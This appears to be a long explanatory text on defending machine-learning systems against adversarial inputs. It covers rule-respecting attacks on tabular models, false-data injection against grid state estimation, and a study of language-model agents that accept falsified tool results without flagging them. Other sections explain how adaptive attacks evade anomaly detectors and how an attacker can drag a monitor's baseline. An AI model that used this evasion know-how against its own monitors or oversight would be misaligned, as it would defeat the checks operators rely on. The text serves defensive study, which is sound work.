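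In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues combined an image attack with a solver for logical formulas. The formulas express rules learned from data, and when a record breaks a rule, the solver moves it back into the permitted region. Keeping a schema secret therefore offers limited protection, since an attacker with similar data may be able to work out most of it.

Simonetto and colleagues have built several attacks of this kind. Their gradient method, CAPGD, turns rules into penalties. In simplified form, it looks for an altered record x′ that will

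maximise ℓ(θ; x′, y) − Σ_k v_k(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ℓ is the model's loss on the true label y, and v_k measures how badly x′ breaks rule k. For the rule that years in a job may not exceed age, v could be max(0, years in job − age). It is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation, so the search can tell which way to go. A rule that the bank's software can compute is usually easy for an attacker to turn into a penalty too.

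Their slower method, MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm. It creates many variants of a record and keeps those that best mislead the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules. The combined attack in TabularBench runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA on the records where CAPGD fails.

TabularBench counts an altered record that breaks a rule as a failed attack, as if a validation step had rejected it, so it can be used to compare attackers who ignore the rules with attackers who plan for them. The table below gives the share of harmful cases (loans the borrower didn't repay, phishing addresses and botnet traffic) that a model still recognised. RLN, STG and TabNet are types of neural network.

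| Task | Model | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Loans | STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| Phishing | RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| Botnet | RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| Botnet | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

On the loan data, the attack that ignored the validation rules achieved nothing, so a bank that tested its validation only with that attack would think it was safe. But the attack that obeyed the rules got every bad loan past the RLN model. On phishing addresses with the STG model, the two attacks did about equally well, so the rules gave almost no protection even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. Models also differ greatly in how well they resist attack under the same rules, and their ordinary accuracy does not predict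 these differences.

Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked records, helped more than the rules in several cases. It raised RLN's result under the rule-obeying attack from 0.0% to 63.0% on loans and from 10.8% to 56.2% on phishing. But another network, VIME, improved only from 2.4% to 10.4% on loans, and STG became much worse, recognising only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack.

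The attacker in this benchmark is much better equipped than a typical loan applicant. CAPGD needs access to the model's internal workings, and MOEVA creates about 10,000 variants of each record. The benchmark also assumes that a small change leaves the true answer the same, which isn't guaranteed in tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant who goes from employed to unemployed. Only one field changes, but the applicant is a higher risk. Similarly, someone who truthfully asks for a smaller loan may deserve a better score, so some of the benchmark's successful attacks could be changes that also alter the true answer.

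The later study by Silva and colleagues shows that an attack can work well within rules without access to a model's internals. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, tracks how far numbers normally vary and which categories occur together, and changes records only within those patterns. It changed 89.2% of CatBoost's predictions, more than HopSkipJump did without restrictions. It took 0.17 seconds for all 1,000 records, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes.

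Silva and colleagues combine such results into a robustness score from 0 to 100 that discounts unrealistic records. In the worst case, their model scored 73 against the unmodified image attacks but 13 against attacks suited to tables. A team that used only the image attacks would have called the same model "robust". The evidence is narrow because it comes from one model with four features, and the rules covered whole numbers and categories but no relations between fields. The test also did not show that the altered traffic would still work as an attack. For example, a change of protocol could easily disable it.

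### What an attacker can really change

TabularBench treats 19 of its 47 loan features as fixed because the lender controls them. In the botnet data, 432 of 756 features can change. Botnet operators can add connections but not remove the ones the attack needs, and no packet may exceed 1,500 bytes. A phishing site's operator can choose the length and characters of its web address fairly freely, but the model also uses the site's page rank and presence in search results, which are harder for a new site to obtain.

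An applicant to the bank can easily state any purpose for a loan. An applicant who asks for a smaller loan gets less money. Supporting a false income takes documents from a forger or a friend with a company, and exposes the applicant to prosecution. A good repayment record at a credit agency takes years to build. The bank can check some of these fields elsewhere, but it often cannot verify the purpose of a loan when it makes its decision.

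Costs also depend on the attacker's intentions. At 8% interest, stretching a €12,000 loan from three years to five adds about €1,060 in interest. This would discourage a borrower who intends to repay from lengthening the term just to get a better score, but not someone who plans to disappear with the money, because they will never pay the interest.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that Kireev and colleagues built such costs into an attack in 2022. The attack treats every possible version of a record as a point in a network, and every permitted change as a link with a cost. It searches for the cheapest route to a version that the model misjudges. If changing the purpose and the term is enough for approval, a fraudulent applicant pays nothing. If approval also requires a forged payslip that costs, say, €200, that is still little compared with €12,000.

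A thief paying with a stolen card can choose the amount, the time and the shop, but can't change the cardholder's past purchases. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention that changing the amount from €100 to €101 could be enough to deceive a fraud model. That change makes almost no difference to the thief, and no sensible validation rule would reject a payment of €101.

Malware authors can change almost anything in a file as long as the program still does its job, and adding material is usually easier than removing it. In TabularBench, malware classifiers with standard training lost at most two percentage points under attack, but their 24,222 features made the search for evasions difficult, and a failed search doesn't prove that no evasion exists. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020), Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted pieces of harmless Android apps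 into malicious ones, rather than altering numbers in a table that might not match any possible file. Each result was a complete app, so its features were automatically consistent, including those changed as side effects of the added code. The modified apps evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it.

### Comparing several measurements

Rules that require fields to agree are stronger when the fields come from separate measurements. Power-grid operators have long used this type of check. They can't directly measure everything they need to know about a grid, so they calculate its state from many meter readings. The calculation uses the physics of the network rather than a learned model, but it has a weakness that applies to consistency checks in general.

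Let x be the unknown state, z the list of readings and e the ordinary measurement errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state:

z = Hx + e

The operator estimates the state by least squares and calculates the residual r, the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain:

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz and r = z − Hx̂

If the residual is larger than a set limit, at least one reading is probably wrong and the operator rejects the data. Real systems give accurate meters more weight, which doesn't affect the argument.

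Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to get around this check. The attacker chooses any false change c to the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate is wrong by c, but the residual is unchanged. A stricter limit on the residual can't help, because any limit that accepts the original readings also accepts the manipulated ones.

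Suppose three meters measure the same quantity, so H is a column of three ones and the estimate is the average of the readings. The operator allows a residual of up to 0.5.

| Readings | Estimate | Size of the residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | Accepted |
| 15.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 11.7 | 4.1 | Rejected |
| 15.0, 15.1, 9.9 | 13.3 | 4.2 | Rejected |
| 15.0, 15.1, 14.9 | 15.0 | 0.1 | Accepted |

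Raising one meter by 5 sets off the alarm, but raising all three by 5 does not. In the third row, the check detects a problem, but the meter furthest from the estimate is the unaltered one, at 9.9. If the operator recalculates without it, the two false readings agree and pass. Small changes can also pass without any coordination. Raising only the first meter by 0.3 gives a residual of about 0.3 and shifts the estimate by 0.1.

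The attacker has to know H and be able to alter every meter that the false state would affect. If some meters are protected from alteration, a has to be zero for them, so H_P c = 0, where H_P contains the rows of H for those meters. If the protected meters alone determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0 and no attack of this form exists. In the example, one protected meter is enough.

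Checking an input against other sources helps only if the attacker can't manipulate all of them. An applicant might state an income of €42,000 and attach a payslip and an employer's letter that both confirm it. The agreement between the three figures is weak evidence because the applicant supplied them all. A figure that the bank obtains directly from the tax office would be more useful than several more documents from the applicant.

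### False results from an agent's tools

The same problem affects agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as database queries. A tool can run without an error and still return something false. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives an example in which an agent asks which shop had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the correct amount, $450,000, with the wrong shop's name. Both values are valid and the amount is plausible, so type and range checks don't detect the error.

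Tao and Yin inserted a program between agents and their tools to change some of the results the tools returned. The underlying tables stayed correct, so an agent could find the right answer by looking at the rows again. In the main experiment, a GPT model worked on 118 tasks in each of three agent frameworks.

| Framework | Correct answers with true results | Correct answers with false results | Accepted the false answer without noticing or checking | Recovered |
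|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% | 33% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% | 15% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% | 32% |

The last two columns cover only the runs in which a false result reached the agent, which were 74% to 86% of the total. "Recovered" means that the agent answered correctly after pointing out a problem or making a fresh check. Some of the remaining runs also ended with a correct answer, but no recorded check explains why.

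Agents rarely mentioned that a result looked wrong. Tao and Yin's automatic scoring missed most such remarks, so the human reviews are more reliable. Reviewers found an explicit warning in 1 of 77 runs with a false result, and in 4 of 94 in an earlier sample. The agents still recovered in 60 of those 77 runs, usually without saying that anything had been wrong, though many of these runs included a second attempt that the researchers had built in.

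Without such help, agents checked some kinds of false results more often than others. Averaged over nine combinations of model and framework, they made a fresh check in 17% to 21% of cases when the false result was a total, a ranking or a label. The rate was 44% to 67% for outdated definitions, swapped column meanings and misleading search results. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checked only 3% of false numerical results, but 76% of false results about labels, definitions and evidence.

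A simple second attempt helped a lot when only the first result was false. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89% of the 118 tasks correctly in one attempt, and 100% when it started again without being given its first answer. When the second attempt received the first answer with an instruction to verify it, the score was 90%. This suggests the first answer influenced the check, but the difference may come partly from the scoring, because human reviewers judged both methods right every time on a subset of 20 tasks. The second attempt roughly doubled the average running time, from 17 to 36 seconds.

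The benefit of a second attempt depends on the data the agent finds. In a controlled test on 24 tasks from three public tables, Tao and Yin chose which data an agent received after an initial false result. With true data, starting again gave the right answer in 48 of 48 runs, and reviewing the earlier work did so in 47 of 48. When every relevant value was false, both methods failed in all 48 runs. The first condition corresponds to the three-meter example with the attacker controlling one meter, and the second to the attacker controlling all three.

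In a further 1,572 runs, later results could also be false. In 101 of these runs, agents made a fresh check and still accepted the false answer, and in 78 of those 101, every relevant check had returned something false. The tables in the study were small, most with a dozen rows or fewer, and the agents could reread them as often as they liked. None of the 133 original tasks offered an independent second source, so if the table itself had been wrong, rereading it would only have confirmed the error.

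## Can a detector recognise adversarial inputs that break no rule?

A fraudster who changes a payment from €100 to €101 breaks no rule, and attacks that respect a table's constraints are designed to produce such records. Researchers have therefore built detectors that give each input x a score s(x) for how unusual it is and refuse the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The operator can then discard the refused input or refer it to a person.

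Operators can set the threshold τ using harmless data alone. For a false alarm rate of 5%, they choose τ so that 5% of a harmless sample scores above it. This keeps the rate near 5% as long as later inputs resemble the sample. It doesn't determine how many attacks the detector catches, which depends on what the score measures and whether an attacker can keep it low.

### Comparing predictions before and after simplification

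Most of this research concerns images, which an attacker can change in an enormous number of ways. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed removing detail the model doesn't need and checking whether its prediction changes.

The model first makes a prediction for the original image. The software then produces simplified copies, for example one with fewer shades of colour and one in which each pixel takes the median value of its neighbourhood. The model makes a prediction for each copy, and the score is the largest difference from the original prediction:

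s(x) = max_k Σ_i |g(x)_i − g(x_k)_i|

Here g(x)_i is the model's probability for label i on the original image, and g(x_k)_i is the same probability for the k-th copy. Suppose the model assigns 95% to "dog" and 5% to "cat" on the original, but 10% to "dog" and 90% to "cat" after smoothing. The score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7, which is close to the maximum of 2, while a harmless picture should score near 0.

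Simplifying an input works because it undoes many small changes. If the software reduces a greyscale image of a digit to black and white, raising a pixel's brightness from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect, since both values round to 0.

Xu and colleagues tested the method with eleven existing attacks. It caught 98% of the successful adversarial images of handwritten digits at a false alarm rate of 4%, and 85% of those made from small colour photos at a rate of 5%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1.3% reduced the share caught on the colour photos to 62%.

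Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. On the colour photos, the detector caught only 21% of the successful images from one of the oldest and simplest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing removes small changes well but not the larger ones that this attack makes.

The bank could similarly round the numbers in a record. Rounding payments to the nearest €10 would undo the change from €100 to €101. But honest customers may also get a different prediction after rounding, particularly from models made of decision trees, whose output can jump at a threshold such as an income of €30,000. Xu and colleagues tested only images, so the false alarm rate on loan data is unknown.

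### Measuring distance from normal data

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use these lists to measure how far an input is from the training data. For every layer, their method computes the average list μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers normally vary together. The distance of a new input x from the nearest class is

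d(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the layer's output. This is the square of what statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose the income and debts columns of a loan table each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so people with high incomes usually have high debts. One applicant is 2 units above average in both, and another is 2 units above average in income and 2 below in debts. Both are at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average. But d takes the covariance into account, so it is 4.4 for the first applicant and 40 for the second, whose combination is much rarer.

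Before measuring, the method shifts the input slightly towards the nearest class, which improves detection. It then combines the distances from all layers into one weighted score and compares the score with a threshold. *Igeood* (2022), a later paper on unusual inputs, explains that a small model learns the weights from a mixture of normal and abnormal examples. A new attack could therefore show up mainly in layers that received little weight because they did not help detect those abnormal examples.

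### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows it completely, and one who knows its design but not its exact parameters.

Some detectors failed even against the unaware attacker. One examined the model's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81% and flagged 28% of harmless photos. Another used a statistical test to compare whole sets of images, but the test showed no significant difference between genuine and adversarial photos, even with 10,000 photos in the set.

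A third detector used a difference its designers had found by breaking images down into their main patterns: adversarial digits contained more of the rare patterns than genuine ones did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the images, which is almost entirely blank in this dataset. The attacks had changed some of the border pixels. The difference disappeared on colour photos, which have no blank border. An attacker could also avoid detection on the digits by leaving the border unchanged.

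Carlini and Wagner then attacked the model and the detector together. To the usual search for a small change that misleads the model, they added a penalty for being caught, much as the attacks on tables add penalties for broken rules. For one of the detectors, the task was to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ_model(x′) + ℓ_detector(x′)]

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and c balances the size of the change against the other aims. The term ℓ_model falls as the model moves towards the attacker's label, and ℓ_detector is positive as long as the image looks too unusual.

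The table shows four of the detectors. The last two columns give the average distance between the original image and the successful adversarial one, first without the detector and then when the attack also had to evade it.

| What the detector uses | Images | Caught when the attacker ignores the detector | Change needed without the detector | Change needed to evade it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the model | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
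| A second network that examines the image | Digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| The model's inner layers | Colour photos | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first two detectors caught nearly all the adversarial inputs from an attacker who didn't know about them, but none from an attacker who did, and who had to alter the inputs only slightly more. Secrecy didn't help much either. When Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker a different half of the training data and no access to the defender's copy of the model with the extra class, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

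The last detector in the table did best. It runs the model 30 times with random parts switched off and flags the input if the predictions disagree. The first combined attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner found that their formula had made the search work badly, so they wrote a new one that looks for images the model misjudges under many random settings at once. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, though on colour photos it needed changes about five times as large as before, which were still invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner called this the only detector of the ten that was not completely broken, but testing it with only the first attack would have made it look much stronger than it was.

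### Testing detectors since 2017

Feature squeezing was not among the ten, but Xu and colleagues tested it themselves against an attack designed to keep the detector's score low. With no limit on the changes and any wrong label counted as a success, the attack worked on 68% of digits, though many of the resulting images looked obviously wrong. With a common limit on how much each pixel may change, it worked on 1%. When Xu and colleagues randomised the rounding threshold, the 68% fell to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for several thresholds at once raised it to 47%.

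However, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks with stronger settings could readily get past the combined detector with little visible distortion. Xu and colleagues had also run their adaptive test only on the digit dataset, which Carlini and Wagner had warned against relying on alone.

Papers from 2026 still report good results against attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a detector trained on one attack also performed well on four others. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold for a 2% false alarm rate on clean images, then tests the detector on other datasets and other attacks. Such tests are useful because operators don't know which attack to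 expect, but good results on new attacks don't show that a detector can withstand an attack designed to evade it.

Recent work therefore more often includes an informed attacker. *Learning to Verify* (2026) argues that a credible evaluation has to attack the detector directly and report how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector doesn't appear strong only because the attack was weak. *GraphRectify* (2026) tests against attacks that target the model and the detector jointly. *USAD* (2026), which compares a group of inputs with clean data, gives the attacker full access to the model and the detector.

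*GeoDetect* (2026) measures how close an input is to others in a reference batch. In one of its tests, the attacker knows the model, the kind of detector and the score, but not the clean images in the defender's batch. Keeping those images secret may add little protection. Carlini and Wagner attacked a related detector using only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, and succeeded with changes no larger than those of a fully informed attacker.

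One detector held up in its designers' adaptive test, but it classifies series of queries rather than single inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack could evade it only by adding a lot of noise. In all these papers, the detector's designers also ran the attack and had to find the weaknesses in their own work, so the adaptive results deserve some caution until other people have tried to break the detectors.

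In their 2025 assessment, Vassilev and colleagues are sceptical about detection in general. They name three kinds of defence against evasion that have proved resilient, and none is a detector. The first is adversarial training. The second, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and uses the most common prediction, which makes it possible to prove that small changes can't alter the result. The third, formal verification, proves this by analysing the network, but it works poorly for large networks. All three reduce accuracy or require a lot of computing.

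### How a detector could become a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an input.

Suppose a model with a detector is robust at distance ε for an input x. It accepts x and labels it correctly. For any altered input within distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or refuses. Tramèr uses this model to build a classifier that never refuses. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier

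- runs the detector and returns its label if the detector accepts x̂
- otherwise searches all inputs within distance ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label
- guesses at random if no such input exists.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. If the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, the search always finds an accepted input, because x itself is within reach. The search might find another input x′ first, but

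d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is still in the region where the detector accepts nothing with a wrong label.

For example, suppose an input is a single number. The original is 10, its correct label is "good", and ε is 4, so the detector accepts no number from 6 to 14 with the label "bad". If an attacker changes 10 to 12 and the detector rejects 12, the classifier searches the numbers within 2 of it, from 10 to 14. It finds the original 10 or another accepted number and returns "good". If the attacker had changed 10 to 13, the search would have covered 11 to 15 and might have found an accepted "bad" at 15. The classifier's guarantee therefore covers changes of up to 2, half the detector's 4.

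Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can either detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three or correct one.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at distance ε if it refuses every input that lies within ε/2 of an input it labels differently. Letting a model refuse inputs can therefore double the distance at which it is robust, but in principle cannot increase it further.

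### Why a slow classifier still matters

Tramèr's classifier relies on a search that may take too long. A small picture of a digit has 784 pixels. If each pixel could only stay the same or get one fixed step lighter or darker, there would be 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, pictures to check. Cleverer methods can avoid checking them all, but for a neural network none is guaranteed to find an accepted picture in a reasonable time.

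Tramèr nevertheless thinks the result casts doubt on strong claims about detectors, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already make a model classify all the attacked images in its training set correctly, but the model still fails on many new ones. Tramèr's classifier needs no more data than the detector it uses. If a simple detector were as good as its designers' figures imply, a long search would therefore turn it into a classifier far better than any that researchers had built from the same data.

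He made this comparison for 14 published detectors, including both designs above. The table adds two others from 2019, by Miller and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues. "Implied accuracy" is the share of images that the detector's published results suggest it handles correctly at distance ε. The last column shows the accuracy that the best classifier available at the time achieved at half that distance. The distances in the first and third rows measure the change to the whole image, and those in the other rows measure the largest change to any single pixel.

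| Detector | ε | Implied accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, large photos | 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Distance from class averages, small photos | 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues, small photos | 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues, small photos | 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied accuracy was higher than that of the best classifier. These detectors may have been weaker than they looked, which Tramèr considers more likely than an unnoticed breakthrough in classification. Other researchers had already broken several of them.

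The comparison is slightly unfair to some designers, because most had tested only fixed attacks and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. Xu and colleagues had said that adaptive attackers needed further study, so the table gives a reason not to read feature squeezing's 67% as a worst-case figure, but it doesn't prove that they made a false claim. Someone may still find a way to use extra computing to gain robustness.

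Detectors with a mathematical guarantee fit the theory well. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison was provably correct on 39% of small colour photos if no pixel changed by more than 4/255. This implies that a slow detector could achieve the same accuracy at 8/255. An existing certified detector reached 37% at that limit and was fast enough to use. No attack within the limit can break such a guarantee, but a bank is unlikely to want a model guaranteed to be correct on only 37% of inputs.

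Tramèr's proof also requires a proper distance, which must be the same in both directions. The cost of changing a loan application doesn't meet this condition. Raising a stated income from €24,000 to €42,000 may require a forged payslip, but anyone can understate their income for free. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good detector for loan fraud if cost limits the attacker.

### What attackers do in practice

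Detectors might still be worthwhile if real attackers seldom use methods like Carlini and Wagner's. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes this case with evidence from companies, including data from the phishing detector mentioned earlier. The detector combines several models that examine different aspects of a web page's image, and sends the pages it is unsure about to security analysts. The 100 pages with cropped, masked or blurred images were among 4,600 sent to the analysts.

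The sample, which comes from one product, shows that some criminals use simple methods and that referring uncertain cases to people can expose them. It can't show how common such methods are among all attackers, because it contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A well-optimised attack would make the detector confident that the page is harmless, so the page would never reach an analyst or enter the sample. The figure of 100 in 4,600, or 2.2%, therefore doesn't measure the share of phishing pages that use evasion or the detector's miss rate.

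Face recognition provides similar evidence. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, many by people claiming unemployment benefits fraudulently. The attempts involved masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. This count, too, includes only the attempts the company noticed. Simple methods can also succeed. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man got ID.me to verify fake driving licences by wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

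Researchers disagree about how far to rely on attackers' lack of sophistication. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, argues that outsiders can't see a deployed model's inner workings and usually can't query it. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who observe that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to this type of argument that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by making random changes and keeping the best one. The methods available to criminals may also improve faster than a bank replaces its detector.

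The detectors described here are not necessarily the right defence, even if most attackers use simple methods. Feature squeezing did worst against some of the cruder attacks. If a criminal has blurred a logo, smoothing the image again will probably change the prediction very little, so the score would stay low. A detector for cropped or masked logos should be trained and tested on such logos, along with harmless pages that contain similar images.

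### Refusing an input or asking a person

The response to an alarm matters as much as the detector's score. Xu and colleagues mention a drone that returns to base when its detector finds an adversarial image. A bank can't automatically reject every flagged application, because it would turn away honest people with unusual finances. Referring flagged applications to an employee makes a false alarm less harmful, though the applicant has to wait and the employee's time costs money.

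A reviewer will usually label an adversarial photo of a dog correctly, even without noticing the manipulation, because it still looks like a dog. False information in a loan application is harder to catch, because an employee who sees the same false income of €42,000 as the model has no better way to tell that it is false. The employee needs the authority and time to ask for information from a source the applicant doesn't control.

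An attacker who can resubmit an application may also learn from each refusal which changes look suspicious, so the bank should avoid explaining its detector's decisions in detail. But an attacker who needs many attempts may set off an alarm before one succeeds. Feature squeezing flagged 20% to 25% of the adversarial images that had not fooled the model, compared with 4% to 8% of harmless ones.

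## What can monitoring over time notice?

One false application is a single odd record among thousands, but an attacker who needs forty attempts or sends four hundred applications leaves patterns that monitoring can find and no check on a single input could. Teams can monitor the inputs, the model's outputs, its accuracy once true labels arrive, and each user's series of queries. At Ana's bank, these four signals would respond to different attacks at different times.

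| Signal | Attacks that can move it | Attacks that hardly move it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Many manipulated applications with something in common | One false application, or a few poisoned records in a large batch | Days or weeks, until enough applications have arrived |
| Output drift | A wave of successful evasion, or poisoning that makes the model approve everyone | A backdoor that nobody has used yet | Days or weeks after the decisions change |
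| Accuracy | Poisoning that ruins the model, or evasion on a large scale | An attack that gets one applicant approved | From a few weeks to three years |
| Queries from one user | Repeated trials of similar inputs | An attack prepared on another model | Minutes, after a few dozen queries |

Monitoring applications and approvals together can narrow down the cause of a problem. If approvals rise right after retraining while the applications look the same, the fault probably lies in the new model or its training data. But if applicants earning €24,000 start claiming to earn €42,000, both the applications and the approvals may look ordinary, and the bank finds out only when borrowers stop repaying.

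Accuracy is usually the last thing monitoring can measure, because the labels arrive last. But a borrower who disappears with the money misses the first instalment within weeks, so the bank can use early missed payments as provisional labels. A fraudster could delay discovery by three months by paying the first three instalments, which cost about €1,130 on a €12,000 loan at 8% interest.

The bank also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. An attack that made the model reject good applicants from one district would lower the approval rate there, but not the model's accuracy on the loans the bank granted.

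### How many inputs a drift alarm needs

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to detect that a set of new images differs from older ones. An image contains hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most of the methods first reduce each image to a short list of numbers. They then either test each number separately, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the many tests, or test all the numbers together.

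The experiments used handwritten digits and small colour photos, with 10%, 50% or all of the new images altered. The alterations included adding noise, rotating the pictures, removing examples of one digit and running a simple adversarial attack. Each test was repeated with 10 to 10,000 new images, at a significance level of 5%.

The best method overall measures output drift. It runs old and new images through the operator's existing classifier and compares the probabilities the classifier assigns to each label, so it needs no extra model. The table shows how often it detected a change.

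| New images | All kinds of change | Changes to 10% of the images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 13% |
| 100 | 47% | 25% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 66% | 90% |

The last column averages over tests in which at least a tenth of the images were adversarial, and in some tests all were, so its encouraging results may not apply to smaller attacks. If the bank receives 200 applications a day, it takes five days to collect 1,000, and few attackers would supply 100 of them, a tenth of the total. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that looking for individual outliers might work better when only 10% of the data are abnormal.

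The attack was also one of the easiest to detect. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that a stronger attack could evade a statistical test. Rabanser and colleagues don't offer their method as a defence against a worst-case attacker. Reducing an image to a few numbers discards information, so someone can easily change an image a lot without changing those numbers. Newer detectors that compare groups of inputs, such as USAD, have at least been tested against a worst-case attacker.

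A statistically significant change can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found one between the standard training and test sets of the handwritten digits, a split that researchers generally treat as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which made no real difference to the classifier.

To find out whether a change matters, an operator can train a second model to distinguish old images from new ones and pick the images it is most certain are new. A person labels these, and the operator checks how often the original model gets them right. In experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images in the sample. The method works for images because anyone can immediately label a picture of the digit six. A loan can't be labelled on the day of the application, so an employee at the bank would have to check the documents instead.

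### Telling drift from tampering

A drift test measures how much the data has changed, but it can't identify the cause. If the share of loans for "other" purposes jumps by seven percentage points, the reason may be a bug in the export program, a new product, a broker's advertising or an attack.

Some alarms follow a successful repair. Shankar and colleagues describe how a model can adapt to a fault in an app's sound by retraining on the faulty data. When engineers fix the sound, the model's performance drops again because the app's new data no longer resemble the data it learned from. Big shopping days such as Black Friday also change what people do online, even though nothing is wrong.

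Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also publishes, suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model. This rule of thumb is based on the idea that attackers often want a large effect quickly.

This is a reasonable way to decide which alarm to investigate first, but it is weak evidence about intent. The guidance's own examples of drift include an abrupt change, a column that switches from miles to kilometres. Base rates also matter. Suppose the bank sees 25 sudden changes a year, 24 from software faults and one from an attack. A sudden change would then be an accident 96% of the time, even if every attack caused a sudden change.

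Mistaking an attack for drift is worse than mistaking drift for an attack. An attacker who has read the guidance can manipulate the data slowly, and the team may then treat the change as drift. The usual remedy, which the guidance also recommends, is to retrain regularly on the latest data. If those data contain the attacker's records, the team will train the model on them, as the attacker intended.

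To establish intent, the bank needs information from outside the distribution. It could look at who submitted the unusual records, whether they share an address or a device, and who last changed the export program. The guidance recommends a cryptographically signed log of data changes that allows additions but no edits, which would at least let the bank answer the last question.

An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. Kloft and Laskov (2010) point out in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that someone can send so much nonsense that the false alarms force the operator to switch the detector off. This seems plausible, since Meta's engineers silenced their alerts even when no one was attacking.

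### When the baseline follows the attacker

Monitors have to update their baselines because normal data changes over time. Wages rise, people borrow for different things, and network traffic varies with the time of day. But if a monitor learns from every input it accepts, an attacker can shift its baseline by sending new data, without needing permission to alter stored data.

Kloft and Laskov analysed this for a very simple detector. It calculates the centre c of past data points and accepts a new point x if its distance from c is at most r, the radius of the normal region. After accepting x, it moves the centre by 1/n of the distance to the new point:

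c′ = c + (x − c)/n

If the detector keeps its whole history, n is the number of points so far, so each new point counts for less than the one before. If n is fixed, every new point has the same weight and old points gradually lose theirs.

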